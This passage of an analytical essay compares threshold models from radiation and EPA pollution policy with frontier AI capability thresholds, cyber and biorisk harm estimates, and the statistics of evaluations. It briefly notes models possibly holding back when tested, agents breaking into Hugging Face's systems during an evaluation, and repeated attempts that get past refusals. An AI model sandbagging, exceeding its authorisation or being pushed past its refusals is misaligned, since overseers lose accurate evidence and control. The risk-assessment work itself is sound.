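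A regulator can also permit low doses by tolerating a small risk. Shamoun and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration adopted a tolerated cancer risk of 1 in 100 million in 1973 and raised it to 1 in a million in 1977. Under a linear model, that change permits 100 times the dose. Permitting the new dose at the original tolerance would require a 0.99 probability that the dose is below a threshold.

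### Fine particles

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still estimates what its rules cost industry. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits of air pollution rules* (2026) reports that the change first appeared in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines.

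The EPA gave uncertainty as its reason. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* quotes the agency arguing that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen and their effects have become less certain. The point about lower emissions resembles the argument for a threshold, since both concern effects at low concentrations. But the EPA did not claim that a threshold exists or give a probability for one.

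The EPA's earlier estimates show how much doubt it would take to reverse a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) reports that under President Biden the agency expected up to $77 of health benefits for every $1 spent on reducing fine particles. With an R of 77, the break-even p is 0.987. The 12 experts whom the EPA consulted in 2006 gave an average threshold probability of about 0.025 at 7 µg/m³. Expert K doubted that particles cause any deaths, and his doubts would cut the benefit to about a third, which is still $25 for each dollar. The $77 is the top of the range, and the ratios for some individual rules must be much lower, but even at an R of 5 the break-even p would be 0.8.

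Leaving the benefits out of a dollar comparison has the same effect on the total as setting p to 1. The EPA says that it still considers health and that not pricing a benefit doesn't mean ignoring it. That is possible, but officials then have to weigh an exact cost against a benefit with no figure. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, told KIOS that this makes the benefit easier to ignore. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, suggested to Hirji that the agency could publish a range instead, as it had before. A range would avoid the false precision and keep the estimate.

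*Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Fann, Mork and Hubbell, Resources for the Future, 2026) estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants will do about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, not counting the effects on the climate. Even if there were a 50% chance that the extra pollution did no harm, the expected loss would be $390 billion.

For the turbines, the EPA counted the cost of control in dollars and left out the benefits. That approach can't justify a weaker national limit on fine particles, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets such standards. The EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³ in 2024, but in November 2025, under new leadership, it told a court that the process behind the new limit made it unlawful. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, citing a tracker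 at Harvard, that the court upheld the limit in June 2026 and that another court has given the EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that exceed it.

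## AI capability thresholds read as harm models

AI companies have to decide which of their systems need stronger safeguards, usually before anyone has seen what harm those systems do. Many companies decide by capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation, compared 12 company safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. Under such a policy, a system just below the threshold keeps its ordinary safeguards, while a slightly more capable system that reaches it gets stricter ones.

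A capability threshold makes sense if systems below it add little harm and systems above it could add a lot. If capability is treated as the dose, the simplest harm model that fits this policy is the cut-off threshold. But a developer who thinks harm rises smoothly with capability can also set a capability threshold, at the point where the harm becomes intolerable. It is then a risk threshold stated in terms of capability, much like the "practical thresholds" that the French academies proposed for radiation.

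If harm begins only at the capability threshold, ten systems just below it add no harm, but if harm rises smoothly with capability, they could together add almost ten times the harm that the developer was prepared to tolerate from one.

Some people reject both readings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradition that draws on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. In this tradition, a threshold is a prohibition that needs no harm model to justify it. But someone still has to decide which systems the prohibition covers, which is hard without some idea of how capability leads to harm.

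### From tolerated risk to tolerated capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could derive a capability threshold in three steps. The developer first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a system's capabilities to the harm. Finally, it uses the model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerated level unless the developer added safeguards. If H(c) is the expected added harm from a system of capability c, and L is the most the developer will tolerate, the capability threshold is the value of c at which H(c) = L.

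Other industries have numbers for L. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from different regulators that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

The tolerated level also depends on what it covers. A developer that tolerates $1 billion of expected harm from each of ten kinds of misuse tolerates $10 billion in all. "Added" harm must also be measured against a baseline. A new system might add a great deal of harm compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with a world where rivals already sell equally capable systems. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its competitors' systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the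 others to.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and capabilities are much easier to test. A company that has to stay below a fixed level of risk also has an incentive to produce low estimates. But a company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept can't easily change its mind once it has a product to release. Estimating different risks in the same units also helps it avoid accidentally being strict about one danger and lax about another.

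In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They expected this to make thresholds too strict, since a dangerous capability does no harm if nobody who would misuse it has access to it. It can also make thresholds too lax. A system that makes a common crime slightly easier may do more expected harm than one that makes a rare catastrophe possible, and a company that looks only for possible catastrophes will miss the harm from the common crime.

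### What the companies' frameworks say

Anterola and colleagues compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, using versions of their frameworks up to April 2026. None of the thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons gives a probability or an amount of harm.

Google DeepMind's capability thresholds come closest to a harm model. Its cyber threshold covers systems that could give enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the right quantity, but the framework gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI describes what a system can do. Its "High" threshold covers systems that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and its "Critical" threshold covers systems that can attack well-defended targets with almost no human direction. Anthropic dropped its undeveloped cyber category in February 2026. For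 chemical and biological weapons, it asks for a compelling argument that a system does not significantly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams. This standard refers to likelihood but does not define "significantly".

These differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI introduced the safeguards tied to its High threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

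Anthropic and OpenAI set numerical thresholds for systems that speed up AI research itself, while Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that a year at double speed and three months at five times the normal speed each gain one extra year of progress. They propose three months at five times the normal speed as a common minimum, measured with an index that combines many capability tests. They estimate that Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier trend.

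This threshold is precise, but it concerns the speed of progress, not harm. Anterola and colleagues don't think anyone can yet model how faster AI research would lead to harm, so they took the number five from OpenAI's existing threshold.

### A chain of required steps

Many harmful projects fail if any one of several steps fails. This can produce something very like a threshold even when no individual step has one.

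Suppose a disaster takes six steps, people attempt it 20 times a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. With help from an AI system, an attacker who has completed the earlier steps has a probability s of completing the next one. The probability of completing all six is s⁶, so the expected number of deaths is

20 × s⁶ × 1,000 = 20,000 s⁶.

The table compares this with a one-step disaster, and with a six-step disaster in which every step offers two independent routes, each of which works with probability s. An attacker fails such a step only if both routes fail, so the chance of completing it is 1 − (1 − s)².

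| Chance of success, s | Expected deaths: one step | Six steps | Six steps, two routes through each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 1.3 | 44 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 15 | 352 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 313 | 3,560 |
| 80% | 16,000 | 5,243 | 15,655 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

With one step, harm is proportional to s, as in the linear no-threshold model. With six steps, the curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs very fast. Harm on the flat part is small but not zero, unless some step is impossible.

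If a developer tolerates 10 expected deaths a year, the six-step curve puts the capability threshold at an s of about 28%. If it tolerates only one, the threshold falls to about 19%. A tenfold error in the number of attempts, or in the deaths per success, would have the same modest effect. Because the curve is so steep, a developer using Koessler and colleagues' method can set the threshold reasonably well with very rough estimates of those two numbers.

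Errors in measuring capability matter much more. If tests put s at 28% but it is really 41%, the expected number of deaths is 100 instead of 10.

Alternative routes make the curve less steep, and expected deaths reach any given level at a lower s. With two routes through every step, the developer who tolerates 10 deaths has to set the threshold at 15% instead of 28%. When s rises from 20% to 50%, expected deaths increase more than 240-fold with one route per step and about 80-fold with two. A risk model that leaves out some routes will therefore put the threshold too high.

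Multiplying the step probabilities is exact only if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Someone who completes one difficult step is probably more skilled than average and so more likely to complete the next. Suppose half of the attempts come from experts, who have an 80% chance at each step, and half from amateurs, who have a 20% chance. Using the initial average of 50% for every step gives 313 expected deaths, but the correct figure is about 2,600, nearly all from the experts. Anterola and colleagues address this in their biological model by estimating the probabilities separately for each type of attacker.

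### When one step is the bottleneck

The steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose attackers have a 90% chance of completing each of the first five steps but only a 1-in-2,000 chance of completing the sixth. The expected number of deaths is about 6. An AI system that made the first five steps certain would raise it only to 10, so a system could improve a great deal on most tests while adding little expected harm. If the system instead left the first five steps at 90% and raised the chance of completing the sixth to 50%, the expected number would be about 5,900.

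A capability threshold at that bottleneck would come close to the cut-off model, but it is hard to know whether a system has passed it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the system gives no useful help with the last step, and a 10% chance that it raises the chance of success to 50%. The expected number of deaths is then about 600. To keep it below 10, the developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the system gives no useful help with that step.

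One overlooked route can also make the bottleneck irrelevant. If there is another way through the last step with a 10% chance of success, the expected number of deaths rises from 6 to about 1,200, even if the AI system hasn't improved. So a developer who relies on a bottleneck needs good reason to believe there is no way around it, as well as evidence that the system doesn't help people through it.

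### Asking experts for the harm curve

The AI equivalent of a dose-response study would compare the harm done by systems of different capability. Little such data exists, and there can be none for systems that don't exist yet. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, although the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods.

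Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for points on the curve instead. They first estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack without AI by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They then take about five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts assume that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate the same four quantities for attackers who have that system. A simulation combines the estimates into a distribution of harm for each level of capability. A developer could then say, for example, that if a system solves a certain task, there is a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

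Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, to check that reviewers were paying attention. He objected to all three. This shows he could recognise implausible numbers, at least in a field with a long record of real incidents, but it is weak evidence that the other nine were right.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. With the best AI systems of late 2025, the estimated harm was higher than without AI for seven types and lower for two. The estimates were considerably higher still with a system that could do every task in the study's two sets of tests. The written reasons for the estimates often involved narrow bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure, for example, the reasoning was that the systems of 2025 could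 not yet help with the most sophisticated step, but that a system able to do every test task probably could.

That is the flat-then-steep pattern of a chain, but most of the evidence for it comes from a language model. The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five different experts. The model also gave estimates for the ransomware attacks, and its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

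The two decreases are also doubtful. The language model did give reasons for them, such as the possibility that an unreliable AI tool would mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it had been shown for the world without AI. This alone can lower the expected harm. For quantities, they calculate the mean as

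(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value)/6.

Suppose that without AI the lowest value is 1, the best guess 2 and the highest 40. The mean is about 8.2. If the language model leaves the best guess unchanged but lowers the highest value to 4, the mean drops to about 2.2. Expected harm falls by nearly three-quarters, although the most likely outcome stays the same.

The human experts' estimates, by contrast, became more uncertain as the tasks got harder, with a growing tail of very high values. Their mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a company that planned for a typical outcome would prepare for much less harm than it should expect on average.

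Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. AI systems have also improved since their 2025 study, in which the best system could do 55% of the tasks in one of the two test sets. Anterola and colleagues give about 93% on that set for the best systems of 2026. Those systems are close to the hypothetical system that can do everything, at least on that test set, but even the best systems still fail most of the tasks in the other.

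### A dollar estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues take a similar approach to a specific question, which is how much harm a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add under different conditions of access. For each type of attack they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success,

and then add up the types.

The starting estimate is that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines victim surveys from Britain and the United States with figures for security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but most victims don't report to the FBI.

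Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. The most common is the theft of account details, with 80 million attempts a year. Ten percent succeed, and each success causes a loss of $10,000, for a total of $80 billion a year. They assume that public access to the AI system adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these extra attempts succeed. This adds 1.92 million successes and $19.2 billion of harm a year. The table groups all ten types by the skill they require.

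| Attacks | Harm without AI ($ billion) | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill, very common | 260 | 10–20% | 12–30% | 49.65 |
| Skilled attacks on companies | 150 | 10% | 60% | 18.00 |
| Elite attacks on well-defended targets | 90 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | | | 67.90 |

They compare the total with $1 billion, the amount of damage that a Californian law uses as part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The added harm under public access is 68 times that amount. If the true baseline is between $100 billion and $1 trillion, the added harm is between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion, which is still above $1 billion.

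Apart from the $500 billion, almost all the inputs are the researchers' assumptions. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses so that the ten baselines would add up to the right total. The 60% success rate for skilled attacks comes from Mythos Preview completing the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, which does not measure success against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also calculate that rate by treating an attack as a chain of eight stages. Each stage has at least an even chance of success, but the whole chain succeeds only 8.4% of the time. At that rate, skilled attacks would add $2.5 billion of harm instead of $18 billion, and the total would be about $52 billion.

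Other simplifications could raise or lower the figure. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, who may be best equipped against the common attacks that account for most of the total. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. But the calculation also counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers used the system too, and their success rates rose to the levels assumed for the newcomers in the first two groups, that would add about $96 billion.

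### Harm below the line

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company should strengthen its safeguards once a system can complete the whole simulated attack. No system had done so before 2026, and they regard the first completions as a real change in what AI can do.

Their dollar figures don't show much of a change at that point. The model estimates $49.9 billion of added harm for a system that never completes the attack, $55.9 billion for one that completes it in two of ten attempts, and $67.9 billion for one that completes it in six. So a system below the proposed line would already cause nearly three-quarters of the harm from Mythos Preview, which is far from what a capability threshold assumes, namely little harm below the line and serious harm above it. This is partly because the researchers give every system the same effect on low-skill crime. Less capable systems presumably help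 fraudsters somewhat less. But a great deal of fraud needs only fluent writing, so a test of advanced hacking may well be the wrong way to find the point at which that harm begins.

Anterola and colleagues say that their proposed line would stand even if the dollar figures changed, and it may be a sensible warning sign for the most skilled attacks. But it is more sensitive to luck than they intend. To keep a single lucky run from putting a system over the line, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, one completion always meets this requirement. A system with a 1% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have about a 10% chance of crossing the line in 10 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100.

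### How sure of a threshold would someone have to be?

If the system's capability lies below a harm threshold with probability p, and $67.9 billion is the expected harm otherwise, the overall expected harm under public access is (1 − p) × $67.9 billion. This drops below $1 billion only if

p > 1 − 1/67.9, or about 0.985.

Anterola and colleagues treat the same ratio as a target for safeguards, which would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. They estimate how much different conditions would change it, again using multipliers they chose themselves.

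| Who can use the system | Added harm ($ billion a year) | Threshold probability needed to get below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | 135.8 | 0.993 |
| Anyone, through the company's service | 67.9 | 0.985 |
| Anyone, with stronger filters on its answers | 39.3 | 0.975 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.32 | None |
| The company's own staff only | Under 0.01 | None |

If these inputs are correct, a possible harm threshold doesn't change most of the decisions. Under public access, the expected harm is still $3.4 billion at p = 0.95, where the 95% upper limit falls to zero, and $1.4 billion for someone who is 98% sure that the system adds no harm. With access limited to vetted customers, the expected harm is below $1 billion even for someone who is certain that there is no threshold.

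A p of 0.985 would also be hard to defend. Most of the estimated harm comes from slightly more frequent and slightly more successful fraud, and there is no obvious reason why a system that writes well should have no effect on fraud. Large errors in the inputs are much more plausible. If the number of extra attempts, their success rate and the loss per success were each overestimated by a factor of just over four, correcting them would reduce the estimate to $1 billion without any threshold.

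In effect, the researchers assume that public access adds about 14% to the cost of cybercrime. The added harm would stay below $1 billion only if the increase were less than 0.2%, or less than 1% if the baseline cost of cybercrime is really $100 billion. Nobody has measured the increase, but one that small would be surprising for a tool that attackers find useful. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm is therefore much more secure than the $67.9 billion estimate.

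The $1 billion threshold may not be the right comparison. The Californian law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. If the estimate counted only elite attacks, the ones that could do that much damage at once, the added harm would be $0.25 billion and public access would pass. That result assumes that at most 1% of newcomers' attempts at such attacks succeed. Under the break-even rule, a company should restrict access if the harm this prevents is greater than the benefit that honest users lose, but neither the estimate nor the $1 billion threshold accounts for that benefit.

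### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence could not support a defensible threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to give a useful rate of attempts, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths per success is hypothetical. Experts who misjudge a number for cybercrime may find out from the next year's losses, but there are no comparable data for checking estimates about biological attacks.

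The chain also has a bottleneck at the stages that need materials, equipment and practical skill, where current systems help much less than they do at stages that mainly need information. Large improvements on tests of knowledge may therefore add little to the probability of completing the whole chain. But Anterola and colleagues point out that some of the harder stages have alternative routes, and that automated laboratories and specialised design software are gradually making others easier. They describe the reassurance from the bottleneck as a temporary assumption that someone has to keep checking.

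An expert can still estimate harm conditionally. Murray and colleagues mention Righetti, who estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled a given additional share of science undergraduates to complete a key step. This is a full harm model, with the added number of capable people as the dose. Its weak point is that someone still has to work out how many more people a particular AI system would enable.

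Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold to use once the missing estimates exist. It is based on the ratio of the probability of success with AI to the probability without it. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the estimated ratio exceeded a set value, such as two, and the improvement came from the bottleneck stages.

Like any rule tied to an upper limit, this one leaves out whatever lies above the limit. Suppose experts think there is a 92% chance that a system gives no help with the bottleneck and an 8% chance that it makes success 50 times as likely. On average it makes success about five times as likely, but the 90th percentile is a ratio of one, so the rule would not apply. A ratio also leaves out how likely success was to begin with. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse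 than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Doubling a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing, while doubling one in a thousand could add many deaths. A developer can't tell which case it faces without a baseline, and biology lacks one.

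## Limits of the calculation for AI capability thresholds

Scientists who study radiation can measure both the dose and the harm, at least at high doses. AI capability has no agreed unit, and there is hardly any record of harm from very capable systems. The harm from a given system also depends on how much computing power people give it, who can use it and how well potential victims defend themselves. Only some parts of the radiation method still work under these conditions.

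### No unit of dose

Twenty milligray is twice as much radiation as ten, but a system that scores 60% on a test isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 30%. Without a unit of capability, it means little to call a harm model linear. Suppose harm doubles whenever the length of task that a system can complete doubles. A graph of harm against task length is then a straight line through the origin, as in LNT, but a graph of the same harm from the same systems against the number of doublings is almost flat at first and then rises steeply. The slope, the shifted threshold model and the DDREF all depend on the scale the assessor chooses.

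The existence of a threshold doesn't depend on the capability scale. If systems below some point do no harm, changing the scale doesn't alter that fact or the probability p that a particular system is one of them. An assessor can therefore still multiply the harm otherwise expected from that system by 1 − p.

The scale matters again when the assessor chooses p. Suppose harm begins somewhere between systems that can do one-hour tasks and systems that can do 100-hour tasks. If every number of hours is equally likely to be the threshold, a system that can do 10-hour tasks has a 9% chance of having passed it. If every doubling of hours is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance is 50%.

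Even the ranking of the systems can depend on the test. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, while its advantage at finding them was less clear. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions Anthropic's decision not to run new threshold evaluations on Opus 4.8. Anthropic reasoned that the model did not advance on Mythos. Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic gave those results little weight.

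A test score also reflects what a model can do more than what a person can do with its help, much as the strength of a radiation source differs from the dose someone absorbs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that leading experts averaged 22% on a virology test, while novices with language models scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%.

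A threshold defined as a ratio of scores can also be impossible to reach. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) discusses a trial in which Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the average score of people with only the internet. That average was 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which no system could reach if the highest possible score was 100%.

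A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by testing one well-defined task, such as the simulated attack on a company network, under fixed conditions. This gives the developer and an outside auditor a definite result to check, though it doesn't measure capability in general.

### No harm to extrapolate from

Radiation assessors work downwards from doses at which the harm is obvious. They know that no added dose causes no added harm, and they know roughly how much harm 1 Gy causes, so their models differ mainly at the doses in between. AI assessors have to work upwards, from systems that have done little visible harm to more capable ones. Suppose someone has settled on a capability scale, and systems at levels 1 and 2 have caused 1 and 2 units of harm. At least two rules fit these data perfectly. A system at level 10 will cause 10 units of harm if harm is proportional to the level, but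 512 if harm doubles with each level.

For biological weapons, assessors don't even have the two low points. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes much of experts' disagreement to the fact that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet.

Without a harm curve, a company can still use the cost of a safeguard to work out how much it must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. The filter is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by more than 1 in 2,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, but experts can argue about whether it is plausible, which is easier than drawing the whole curve. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by European and Californian law will improve their estimates.

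### Why one system has no fixed harm

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and a larger token budget lets it do more work on a task. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the simulated attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. They therefore propose that everyone test at 100 million tokens, which makes the results comparable. But attackers can use more, and a system that never completes the attack at 100 million tokens might do so with a larger budget. Tests at several budgets would at least show how fast the success rate rises as the budget grows.

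Their dollar estimates also assume that a system is nearly harmless if only the company's own staff can use it, which leaves out harm from a system that acts without authorisation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes AI agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says such risks apply to internal development as well as public release, so restricting access to staff doesn't remove them.

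Defences change the harm as well. A flaw in widely used software is valuable to an attacker until someone fixes it, and the systems that find such flaws can also help defenders fix them. The human body's response to radiation changes much less from year to year, so data from 1945 are still useful.

Auditors could measure some of these conditions. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking how often fake customers pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring and how easily someone could steal the model. Success rates for single attempts can understate the risk from repeated attempts. OpenAI found that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If refusals were the only safeguard, and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times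 would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

No authority can yet hold every company to a common standard. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's law penalises developers only for breaking their own rules.

### What a few test runs can establish

Suppose a system never completes the simulated attack in ten runs. If its true completion rate is r, the probability of that result is (1 − r)¹⁰. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the highest rate compatible with the result satisfies

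(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives r = 0.31.

The system could therefore have a true rate of up to 31%, well above the 20% that GPT-5.5 achieved in its ten runs. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list a rate below 5% for several systems that failed all of their 10 or 15 attempts. By the same calculation, showing that a rate is below 5% would take 72 failures in a row.

The proposed rule requires stronger safeguards after a single completion, which shows that the rate is above zero. The table compares this rule with a more cautious one, which requires them unless the interval rules out a rate above 5%.

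| Completions | Range for the true rate | Act if a rate of zero is ruled out | Act unless a rate above 5% is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | No | Yes |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | 3–56% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 26–88% | Yes | Yes |
| 0 of 72 | 0–5% | No | No |
| 1 of 110 | 0.02–5% | Yes | No |

With only ten runs and no completions, the two rules give opposite answers, and choosing between them means deciding who has the burden of proof. A company that wants to avoid new safeguards has an incentive to run as few tests as possible under the first rule, but has to run many under the second. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs in advance, which removes the incentive to run few tests, but the number still has to be large enough for repeated failures to be meaningful evidence that the model lacks the capability.

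The intervals also show that ten runs provide little evidence about which system is more dangerous. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the same true rate, a gap as large as two completions against six would occur about one time in six. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only three completions.

All of these figures account only for chance. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, or the testers might not know how to get its best performance. More runs wouldn't correct either error.

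### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with hands-on laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading language models, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

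The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone began with a 50% probability that the models made no difference, the null result would raise that probability to about 60% if the alternative is a doubling, or 78% if it is a tripling.

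Pooling all five tasks gives a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues calculate that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They made this calculation after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

If Hong and colleagues' estimates are roughly lognormal, the 90th percentile of the ratio is about 2.1 for a typical task and 1.9 for the three core tasks together. Both are close to two, which Anterola and colleagues suggest as a possible threshold for biology. Their rule concerns complete attacks, so it doesn't strictly apply to this trial. But a study that finds no significant effect can still come close to crossing a threshold applied to the upper end of an estimate.

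The trial is weak evidence for a harm threshold. It measured laboratory success, which is only part of the path to harm, and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Five novices completed the three core tasks with the internet but no AI. On the easiest task, growing cells, 55% of the internet group succeeded. This fits the argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that inexperience is a poor safeguard.

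Hong and colleagues also report that people who used the language models more did no better at growing cells, which they take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But the interval for that comparison is wide enough to include a substantial benefit from heavier use. People who were struggling may also have asked the models for more help, which would hide a benefit.

The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Advice from 2026 models was more accurate. Newer models could help much more if wrong advice held people back, but better advice would make less difference if the main obstacle was manual skill. Only another trial could show how much each obstacle matters.

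### When developers can't tell

Companies have to release systems before such questions are settled, and several have adopted stricter safeguards without concluding that a system needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains this decision for Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than an earlier model on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it added the safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them if further evaluation showed that the model was below it.

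Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude wrote much better plans, with fewer critical errors, than those with only the internet. An earlier laboratory trial found no benefit, but it involved only eight people and fairly basic tasks, which everyone did surprisingly well. Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations published by mid-2025 did not show that AI could enable amateurs to make such weapons, but they still think the precaution was largely justified. They consider low scores on these tests reassuring but high scores hard to interpret.

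Almost a year later, the threshold was no easier to apply. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic writes that it is "hard to be confident" about whether a model passes the lower biological threshold. Anthropic adds that the higher threshold, read literally, would cover "many models already", and that it will probably revise that threshold. The wording was about helping people who want biological weapons, and Anthropic has since changed it to something closer to replacing expert knowledge. The old wording may well have been poor, but outsiders can't tell whether the revision corrected the definition or raised the tolerated risk, because the threshold didn't specify an amount of harm.

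Other developers have made similar decisions. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High biological threshold without "definitive evidence" that it had. More recently, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with biological safeguards, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" (CB-1 is the lower threshold).

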